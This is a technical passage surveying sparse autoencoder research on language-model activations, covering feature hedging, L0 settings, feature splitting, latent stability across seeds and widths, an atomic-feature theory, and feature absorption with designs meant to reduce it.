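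The researchers tested for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to an existing SAE and continuing training. If an old latent had contained part of a factor that a new latent now represented, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. In SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, the old latents changed in this way far more than chance would predict, especially at widths of 4,096 and below. The effect was much smaller at a width of 65,536 but never reached zero. In one case, a new latent represented style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most of this factor represented "rel", an attribute that web pages often use to link to style sheets.

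Making a dictionary narrower therefore reduces one kind of mixing and increases another. The Matryoshka SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues, for example, consist of nested dictionaries of increasing width. Each must reconstruct the input by itself, so the first latents have to be general. Their decoder directions overlapped less than those of standard SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues take as a sign of fewer combinations. But the smallest nested dictionaries are narrow, and Chanin and colleagues found more hedging in them.

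### The effects of a wrongly set L0

A dictionary can also have enough latents but too few active ones. In the example above, each input contained two factor values, but *k* = 1 let the dictionary use only one latent. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this problem with five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an average L0 of 2 recovered all five features. When another SAE started from the correct solution and trained with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature, which was negative if the correlation was negative.

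Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the experiment with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. At an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others were mixed. The mixed dictionary at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the correct directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it. Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which at a low L0 would rank the correct dictionary below a mixed one.

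Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. As a rough guide, the researchers used the average overlap between decoder directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in their toy models. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best at around that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Google suggests 30 to 60 for one of its Gemma 3 models, although the best value may differ between models. The overlap measure is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one, because in one layer of Gemma it hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values. The right L0 may also differ from latent to latent.

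### When sparsity should recover crossed factors

The mathematical guarantees apply to inputs with few features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover every feature if the dictionary is wide enough, the features' directions do not overlap positively, and almost every input contains at most one feature. The last condition fails when objects have both a colour and a shape. The guarantee in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per input, up to a fixed limit. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the directions must also satisfy a condition such as low overlap, and that researchers do not know whether SAEs learn such dictionaries. An SAE might still find the factors when these conditions fail, but the proofs do not guarantee it.

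Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give a reason to expect separate latents in many cases. They imagine a model that represents an ordered pair of items by adding two vectors, one for each position. Each item has each of *m* possible features with probability 1/*m*, independently of the others. They argue that dictionary learning would find 2*m* directions, one for each feature in each position, far fewer than the *m*² possible pairs. If *m* is 100, a particular feature occurs in a particular position in 1% of inputs, but a particular pair occurs in only 0.01%. About 37% of items have no features, so features in one position often occur without any in the other.

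In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) report experiments that support this view. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on activations generated from up to 100 features, each present independently in 20% of inputs. They then compared the latents active on two features together with those active on either feature alone. The two sets would differ if the pair had a latent of its own. The overlap was typically between 0.8 and 1, with the lower values mainly in narrow dictionaries. A high overlap does not prove that each latent follows one feature, since a very narrow dictionary may use the same few latents for many inputs. But the result is very different from that of the two-by-two experiment, and the main difference in the data is that these features often occurred without each other.

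Recovery is worse in more realistic data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, some of them correlated or nested, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on them. It scored how well each latent detected its closest feature using F1, which is 1 when there are no misses or false alarms. The best SAE design averaged about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with labels reached 0.97. Stronger correlations improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1. Every feature in these data was a straight direction, so curved representations cannot explain the errors.

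A sparsity penalty should therefore recover crossed factors when their values often occur apart, each factor has many values, and correlations between factors are weak. The dictionary also needs a latent for every value and an L0 at least as high as the number of values usually present. Combination latents are most likely when two factors have few values, always occur together, and keep the same relative strength. If the factors are correlated and either the width or L0 is too low, partial mixtures are more likely.

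By these conditions, colour and shape should be easier to separate in text than in pictures, because a sentence can mention red without mentioning a shape, but a visible object has both. Tense and number in English verbs are closer to the two-by-two case, because "is", "are", "was" and "were" are the four combinations of two tenses and two numbers. A latent that responds only to "was" could result from the penalty even if the model represents tense and number separately, but it could also reflect a direction the model has for the word itself.

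## Feature splitting and the stability of features across dictionaries

Researchers can train several dictionaries on the same model and compare them to learn how much latents depend on the training procedure. One of the first such comparisons revealed feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a wider dictionary replace one broad latent. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recount that a wider dictionary had three latents in its place: one for letters in base64 strings, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary characters.

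This split partly follows a dimension people would name, since letters and digits are familiar kinds of character. But the third latent depends on a different property, because strings that encode ordinary characters also consist of letters and digits.

Dictionaries can also divide a continuum. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) identifies eight latents in a very wide dictionary that respond to different colours. Hue changes gradually, so the latents might describe the colours about as well if all the borders between them were shifted by a few degrees. The paper also reports twelve latents related to months. The year is a continuum too, but the calendar divides it at points people recognise. The researchers did not trace either group back to a single broad latent in a narrower dictionary, so neither is an observed split.

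When a latent splits, the loss may not favour borders that people would recognise. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised split in which the new latents all have the old latent's decoder direction, and exactly one of them is active wherever the old latent was, with the same activation. The reconstruction, L0 and L1 therefore stay the same however the new latents divide the inputs. In real splits the directions usually differ, which can lower the reconstruction error, but along a continuum many borders may lower it about equally. If so, the borders should move when researchers retrain the dictionary.

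### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues tested whether wider dictionaries only subdivide what narrower ones already contain. They trained eight SAEs, with widths from 768 to 98,304, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They then "stitched" dictionaries together by adding latents from a wider one to a narrower one. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the narrower dictionary lacked, and they called it a novel latent. If it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated information already in the narrower dictionary, and they called it a reconstruction latent. Instead of adding reconstruction latents, they used them to replace their counterparts in the narrower dictionary.

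Of the 1,536 latents in the wider dictionary, 657 were novel, meaning that they had no close counterpart in the dictionary of width 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the narrower dictionary's average error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The wider dictionary's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. So the narrower dictionary had mostly left the phrase out, rather than representing it more coarsely as feature splitting would suggest.

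Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the narrower dictionary, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues took this as a sign that wider dictionaries combine factors, as when "blue" and "square" become "blue square". To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four to reconstruct each direction.

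The direction for Albert Einstein was roughly a sum of meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The direction for the Android operating system included meta-latents for mobile phones and operating systems, but also one for Californian cities. Given only the labels of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the latent's own label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of about the same width.

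The meta-SAE result is weaker evidence than the stitching results. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance among the directions, and the unexplained part may include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous scientists. It also had its own sparsity limit, so its units are no more certain to be basic than the latents it breaks down. Even a latent whose direction is a sum of others can track something people treat as separate. For example, people can judge whether a passage mentions Einstein, although every such passage also mentions a scientist.

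Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary width gives a complete list of indivisible units, and advised researchers to choose the width that suits their task. Their experiments provide stronger evidence that the lists are incomplete than that the units can be divided.

### When two latents count as the same

All such comparisons need a rule for matching latents. Suvorikova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of similarity. Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Activation similarity compares when and how strongly the latents are active. If their activations are h₁ and h₂, and E stands for the average over inputs, it is

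E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] × E[h₂²])

Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when researchers remove each latent's contribution.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely. The two halves of an idealised split have the same direction but are never active together, so their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Two latents with perpendicular directions and always equal activations have a decoder similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1. If the rest of the model is linear, causal similarity is approximately the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after the later layers transform them. Latents that are never active together therefore have no causal similarity, even if they have the same direction.

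Most researchers match latents by decoder direction and require a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45.6 degrees. In the earlier example with two colours and two shapes, "red" and "red circle" are 45 degrees apart, so their similarity is 0.707. If "red" is paired with "red circle", "circle" with "blue circle", "blue" with "blue square", and "square" with "red square", every pair passes. The two dictionaries would then appear to agree completely, although one separates colour from shape and the other has only combinations.

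The same threshold is also lenient for activations. In an idealised split, the similarity between the old latent and a new one is the square root of the new one's share of the old one's squared activation. A new latent with half the total passes (0.71), while one with a third fails (0.58). Still, a similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. It is good evidence that two latents are related, but not that they stand for the same factor.

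### Dictionaries with different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries of width 32,768 on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. The dictionaries differed only in their random seeds, which determine an SAE's starting values. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times with a similarity of at least 0.7.

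By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of width 131,072 on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. Its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other dictionary was only 0.10, and that latent's label described characters inside longer words. Latents that recurred across seeds still had better labels on average.

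A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when most of its latents do not match those of another dictionary. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one BatchTopK design on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data. The share of latents matching the reference under Paulo and Belrose's rule was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Two dictionaries trained on the full data would probably not match completely either, so the 29% should be compared with a figure below 100%.

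Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of width 16,384 on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, to see which latents recur. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose decoder similarity to it was at least 0.7. They classed about 52% of latents as stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% as unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%. Their matching rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder and lets several latents share a partner, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

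Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They mostly responded to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels and 11% of the labels for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Removing stable latents also did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones, a number chosen to make up for their being active less often.

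Together, the directions of the unstable latents occupied a smaller region of the space than those of the stable latents, and that region was much the same across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often produce different axes for the same region. This resembles the psychologists' finding that any rotation of the axes fits similarity judgements of brightness and saturation equally well.

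However, a model may have axes of its own even if SAEs trained with different seeds find different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs could not recover those 20 individually, even though all of them had gone into the data. The researchers do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way, and in GPT-2 the unstable latents occupy a region much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space.

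Seed tests are most useful for ruling out latents that don't depend on what the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared. The remaining latents could still get high-scoring labels, so the problem would not have been detectable from the labels alone.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues make the best case that dictionaries recover a model's own features. They start from a version of the linear representation hypothesis in which the model's vector for a text exactly equals a weighted sum of feature directions. They call these features atoms. An atom's strength is never negative, and no text has more than *K* active atoms. The directions must also be far enough apart that no combination of up to 2*K* of them nearly cancels out, so two different descriptions with *K* atoms cannot produce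 the same vector.

Their uniqueness theorem also assumes that every set of *K* atoms occurs together somewhere, at strengths varied enough that the resulting combinations don't all lie on a few lines or planes within the space those atoms span. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same size can describe every text exactly with *K* active latents, and no dictionary of any size can do it with fewer. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2*K* active latents on some text.

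To explain the idea, Peng and colleagues imagine a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person would need a second word meaning "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient.

The theorem is consistent with the argument that a sparsity penalty can favour combination latents, because the colour and shape example violates the theorem's richness assumption in two ways. Red and blue never occur together, and every red circle has the same ratio of red to circle. Similarly, when trees appear only beside sidewalks, the combined word "sidewalktree" is better than separate words.

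Real dictionaries are usually too narrow to hold every atom, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. A second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. If pᵢ is the proportion of texts on which atom *i* is active, a dictionary of width *m* recovers the atom whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the sum of these proportions for all atoms beyond the *m* most common, and *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m*. Wider dictionaries leave less in this tail, so they recover more atoms while keeping the common ones.

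The principle requires the dictionary to allow *K* active latents and to come within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. Each text must have exactly *K* active atoms, with strengths that vary continuously, and for any two atoms, each must sometimes occur without the other. A variant of the theorem allows nested atoms, such as a parent that is active whenever one of its two children is. It guarantees latents with the right activation patterns for the parent and both children, but their directions may differ from the original ones.

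Peng and colleagues give computer-checked proofs, so the main doubt is whether real models satisfy the assumptions. The guarantee is also modest. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows with the square root of the dictionary's width, so quadrupling the width only doubles that number. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than this minimum.

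### Tests on two embedding models

If the theory is right, many latents in a narrow dictionary should reappear in every wider one, and dictionaries trained on different texts should share latents. Wide enough dictionaries should also have latents for both general concepts and their special cases. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK dictionaries on about 90 million texts, at nine widths from 512 to 131,072 latents.

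At a width of 4,096, about 70% of the directions had a match in all five wider dictionaries. The table gives this figure for three widths, along with the matches between two Gemini dictionaries with the same width but different seeds.

| Width | Wider dictionaries to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Same width, new seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
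| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The well-known figure of 70% is therefore the highest of the three, although the dictionaries of width 32,768 had only two others to match. Most of their loss in the Gemini model seems to come from changing the random seed, since even a dictionary of the same width matched only 54.5% of the latents. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts. Matching by activation instead of direction gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron at a width of 4,096, so the result does not depend only on matching by direction.

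To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of width 16,384 on five selections of text, including one based on Wikipedia and one without it. Any two dictionaries for the same model shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For comparison, principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, gave a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%. So similar data alone don't make every method agree, but principal components are a weak baseline. Because seeds matter so much at larger widths, some of the disagreement between dictionaries is probably unrelated to the text.

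To test the third prediction, they looked for the single latent that best detected each of several hundred known categories: the first one or two letters of a word, the continent or country of a city, and the biological groups of a species. Average accuracy was highest at a dictionary width of 65,536 or 131,072 latents for every level of every hierarchy.

Some general latents disappeared at intermediate widths and then came back. At a width of 512, one Gemini latent detected nearly all words beginning with "a". At 2,048, the best latent for "a" was active on only 24% of the words beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap", while separate latents covered each group. The directions of these separate latents were mixtures, such as 0.85 of "ab" plus 0.36 of "a". At 131,072, there was again a latent for "a", active on 95% of the "ab" words and 93% of the "ap" words.

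Peng and colleagues compare the mixed directions to molecules, which break up into atoms when the dictionary is large enough. In another example, a single latent at a width of 4,096 responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. The widest dictionary had separate latents for these meanings, so in this case splitting brought the latents closer to distinctions that people make.

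But the researchers had changed the number of active latents along with the width. The dictionaries up to a width of 4,096 allowed 32 active latents per text, and the two widest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every width they tested, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too few active latents, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a low L0 mixes features together. The return of the general latents is therefore poor evidence for an effect of width.

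Allowing more active latents can make dictionaries less stable, so a setting that prevents splitting does not necessarily give the most reproducible latents. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, raising *k* from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%, and Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between seeds at higher *k*. For the Gemini dictionaries of width 4,096, raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered persistence from 73% to 59%, but the wider dictionaries kept their original settings, and this mismatch may explain part of the drop.

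### From stable latents to separable dimensions

Peng and colleagues did not test generative models, which produce text one token at a time, but they suggest studying the internal activations of such models next. Results from those models are less encouraging so far. Paulo and Belrose's 30% for Llama 3 8B is far below 70%, but they compared dictionaries trained with different seeds rather than different widths, and their matching rule also required the encoders to agree. In GPT-2, 52% of latents were stable, which shows that a substantial share can be reproduced in generative models too. Many of the unstable latents in GPT-2 responded to word fragments and punctuation, which may matter less in a vector that summarises a whole text. Training dictionaries of many widths on a generative model, with the same matching rule and enough active latents, would show how far Peng and colleagues' result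 extends.

The weakness of the 0.7 threshold also affects persistence. Peng and colleagues matched each dictionary with every wider one separately, so a latent's partners need not resemble one another. A "red" latent could persist by matching "red circle" in one dictionary and "red square" in the next. They also tried other thresholds, and the highest, 0.8, would exclude this example. The theory predicts that matching latents represent the same atom, so stricter thresholds test it better.

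A latent can match perfectly across dictionaries and still combine dimensions that people treat as separate. If red things in the training data were always round, every seed and width might produce the same "red circle" latent, because it would be the most compact description. Comparing seeds and widths doesn't involve varying shape while holding colour fixed, so a latent that combines the two can pass every comparison.

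Peng and colleagues suggest why atoms might match human concepts anyway. If people and models both describe the world with a few concepts at a time, both may arrive at the same ones. They point out that nearly all languages have words for concepts such as "red", "river" and "five". So far the overlap between models is limited. At a width of 131,072, about 11,000 latents in the Gemini dictionary, or 8%, had a match in the Nemotron dictionary with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. Having a word for a dimension also doesn't mean people treat it as separable, since they have words for integral dimensions such as brightness and saturation.

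## Feature absorption and nested concepts

In some of Peng and colleagues' Gemini dictionaries, the best latent for words beginning with "a" did not activate on most words beginning with "ab". Every word that begins with "ab" also begins with "a", so these factors are nested, unlike colour and shape, which are crossed. Nested factors need a different test of separability from crossed ones, and a sparsity penalty affects them differently.

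### Testing nested factors

As with killing and murder, Garner's filtering task won't work for "bird" and "robin", because every robin is a bird. If people sorted pictures into birds and non-birds, they would know the answer as soon as they noticed a robin.

Part of the filtering test for latents still works. Researchers can compare a "bird" latent's activation on robins and sparrows, and any difference is evidence that it doesn't track "bird" alone. But they can't vary "robin" while holding "not a bird" fixed, because every robin is a bird. The equivalent comparison in people is harder to interpret, because people may recognise some birds faster than others without confusing "bird" with "robin". Still, anyone who knows what a robin is can conclude that it is a bird, so a "bird" latent that doesn't activate on robins doesn't match the human concept, even if it activates on all other birds.

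### Why a sparsity penalty favours absorption

Suppose a model represents "bird" along (1, 0) and whatever distinguishes robins from other birds along (0, 1). It then represents a sparrow as (1, 0), a robin as (1, 1), and anything that is not a bird as (0, 0). No input lies at (0, 1). Two latents can represent these inputs in either of the following ways.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
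| Decoder direction of the bird latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Decoder direction of the robin latent | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Activations on a sparrow | Bird 1 | Bird 1 |
| Activations on a robin | Bird 1, robin 1 | Robin 1.41 |
| L0 on a robin | 2 | 1 |
| L1 on a robin | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

With absorption, the robin latent supplies both the robin and the bird content. The bird latent's encoder direction is (1, −1), which gives 1 for a sparrow and 0 for a robin. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the one with absorption has lower L0 and L1. If 4% of inputs are robins and 16% are other birds, absorption lowers the average L1 from 0.24 to about 0.22.

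Training can also get there gradually. Let δ be the share of the bird content that has moved to the robin latent. On a robin, the bird latent's activation is then 1 − δ and the robin latent's is √(1 + δ²), so

L1 = 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This is 2 when δ is 0, about 1.62 when it is 0.5 and 1.41 when it is 1. Every small step towards absorption lowers the penalty and keeps the reconstruction perfect. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *A is for Absorption* and proved a similar result for a robin latent with the decoder direction (δ, 1), which gets longer as the latent absorbs more. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *C²R* that absorption also lowers L1 when all decoder directions have length one, as in the case above. They also point out that full absorption helps a TopK dictionary by freeing one of the *k* active latents for something else.

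Limiting a dictionary's width makes combination latents for crossed factors less likely, but it doesn't make absorption less likely here, because the dictionary with absorption has two latents, the same number as the one without.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy dataset with four perpendicular features, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, its latent absorbed the common feature's direction, and the common feature's latent did not activate when both were present. The two remaining features were unaffected. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK dictionary, which has no L1 penalty.

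The effect weakens but persists when the nesting or the feature strengths are less regular. In one variant, the common feature's strength varied. The general latent activated at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features had a strength of 1, and it didn't activate at all when the common feature's strength fell to 0.75. In another variant, the rarer feature occurred without the common one 5% of the time, and the general latent activated at 0.67 when both were present. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. A researcher who only checked whether the general latent was active would miss most of it.

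### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word, because it is a general property with many special cases and a clear right answer. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, then a new word, and recorded the model's activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a probe on these activations to detect whether the word started with that letter. In each Gemma Scope dictionary, they then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

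Most letters had one or two latents that clearly stood out, but none of the dictionaries matched the probes' accuracy. Latents in dictionaries with a low L0 tended to be nearly always right when active but missed many words. At a high L0, they missed fewer words but had more false alarms. The L0 with the best balance varied by letter.

One "starts with S" latent had an F1 of 0.81 and responded to most words beginning with "s", but not to "short". A separate latent responded to "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for "s", about a fifth of the general latent's. But its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as the general latent's usual activation, so it contributed about as much of the "s" direction as the general latent usually does.

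To test whether this contribution affected the model's answer, the researchers set each latent's activation on "short" to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the probe's direction from that latent's decoder direction, removing the remainder had no significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore taken over the part of the activation that the model used to name the first letter.

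To measure how common this is, the researchers first had to set aside ordinary feature splitting. In one dictionary, for example, the letter "l" had one latent for capitals and another for lower case, which together covered the letter well. They therefore treated several latents as the main ones for a letter if each additional latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. They counted a word as a case of absorption if it met all of these conditions:

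- The probe identified the letter correctly, but all the main latents were silent.
- The latent whose removal did the most damage had a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025.
- The effect of removing that latent was larger than that of any other latent by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words in which the probe correctly detected the letter. The researchers found absorption in all of the hundreds of dictionaries they tested, including L1 and TopK dictionaries for two other models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. In a later comparison on Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues measured a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

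The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where the general latent is weakly active or where several latents share its content. It also works only up to layer 17 of the model's 26. After that, the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it writes its answer, so removing a latent at the word has little effect.

The rates also depend on supervised probes, so they measure how far the latents depart from a property that researchers chose and labelled. A probe can find a direction for "starts with S" even if the model has no single unit for it. The probes worked on words they had not been trained on, which suggests the direction is shared between words, though variants of the same word may have been in both the training and test sets. For most of what a model represents, nobody knows the right list of concepts or has labels for them, so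 nobody knows how much absorption there is.

### Designs that discourage absorption

The loss of a Matryoshka SAE adds up the reconstruction errors of its nested dictionaries, each made of the first *m* latents:

loss = ‖h − ĥ(first m₁ latents)‖² + ‖h − ĥ(first m₂ latents)‖² + …

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the bird latent but not the robin latent. If the bird latent is active on a robin, the dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If the bird latent is inactive, the error is 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the squared error on every robin, because this dictionary has no robin latent to make up the difference.

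Bussmann and colleagues tested a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents whose smallest nested dictionary had 2,048. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK dictionary, and it needed one latent per letter on average instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

They found the same pattern with meanings, in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for both names and a general latent for female words that still responded to them.

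Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested several SAE designs on artificial activations with known features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best but reconstructed the activations poorly, and at a low L0 many of their latents were dead, meaning never active. Bolik and colleagues note that Google trained its Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries using JumpReLU with an added Matryoshka loss.

The nested dictionaries also cause the feature hedging described earlier. In the example, tilting the bird latent towards (0, 1) would lower the small dictionary's error on robins. This would add some robin content to the bird latent, whereas under absorption its encoder subtracts robin content. Because the two errors have opposite signs, Chanin and colleagues' work on hedging tried to balance them by giving smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. Setting each dictionary's weight to about 0.75 times that of the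 next larger one gave better results than an ordinary Matryoshka SAE or a standard SAE on three kinds of test, including feature splitting. The errors may not cancel for each pair of concepts, even if they cancel on average.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges the dictionary as a tree in which a child latent can be active only if its parent is. If the robin latent is a child of the bird latent, the bird latent must be active whenever the robin latent is, so absorption no longer reduces the number of active latents. Training also adds up reconstruction errors level by level, as in a Matryoshka SAE, and periodically moves dead latents to parents that need more children.

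On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents, absorption was about as low as in a Matryoshka SAE and reconstruction was better. The main drawback was a large number of dead latents. The tree also doesn't guarantee that a child's meaning falls under its parent's. One latent responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active wherever another latent responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". A test of co-activation alone would make the political latent a child of the time latent. It would also make nearly any latent a child of one that was active on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning.

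Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition, which they estimate with a probe for the child's concept. The decoder directions of both parent and child must be among the five closest to the probe's. Many more pairs met this condition in the Tree SAE than in the other designs, but some of the tree's own pairs still failed it.

Consistency regularization, the method of Jin and colleagues, leaves the dictionary's structure alone and adds a penalty that depends on many inputs at once. For a latent and its nearest neighbour by decoder direction, the penalty is

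ρ² × (‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖)

where ρ is the cosine similarity of their directions (or zero if it is negative), and ‖z₁‖ and ‖z₂‖ are the Euclidean lengths of their lists of activations over a batch.

In a batch of 16 sparrows and 4 robins, the bird latent's activation without absorption is 1 on all twenty inputs, and the robin latent's is 1 on the four robins. Their lengths are √20 ≈ 4.47 and √4 = 2, which sum to 6.47. With absorption, the lengths are √16 = 4 and √8 ≈ 2.83, which sum to 6.83. Absorption therefore lowers L1 from 24 to 21.7 but raises the sum of the lengths. Without absorption, ρ² is 0 because the latents' directions are perpendicular. With absorption, ρ² is 0.5, so the complete penalty rises from 0 to about 3.4.

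With 4 sparrows and 16 robins, absorption would lower the sum of lengths from 8.47 to 7.66. Jin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for the sum therefore depends on a condition on how strong the general feature is relative to the specific one. This condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

In their experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the penalty reduced absorption compared with both plain BatchTopK and a design that directly penalises overlapping decoder directions. It didn't make reconstruction worse. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption but reconstructed the activations less faithfully. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty may also suppress latents for distinct features with similar directions. If a model's directions for "robin" and "bird" overlap, separating them would make the dictionary less accurate.

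### Do the latents form hierarchies?

Preventing absorption of first letters doesn't guarantee a sensible hierarchy of concepts. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements for one. Each latent should be interpretable, each child should be more specific than its parent, and the children of one parent should resemble each other. The other four concern activations:

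- When a child is active, its parent is too.
- The parent's activation is usually at least as strong as the child's.
- When a parent is active, at least one of its children often is too.
- The parent's activation rises with that of its most active child.

A dictionary with full absorption breaks the first of these four rules. One with partial absorption can satisfy the first rule but break the second and fourth, because the parent is active but too weakly. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption.

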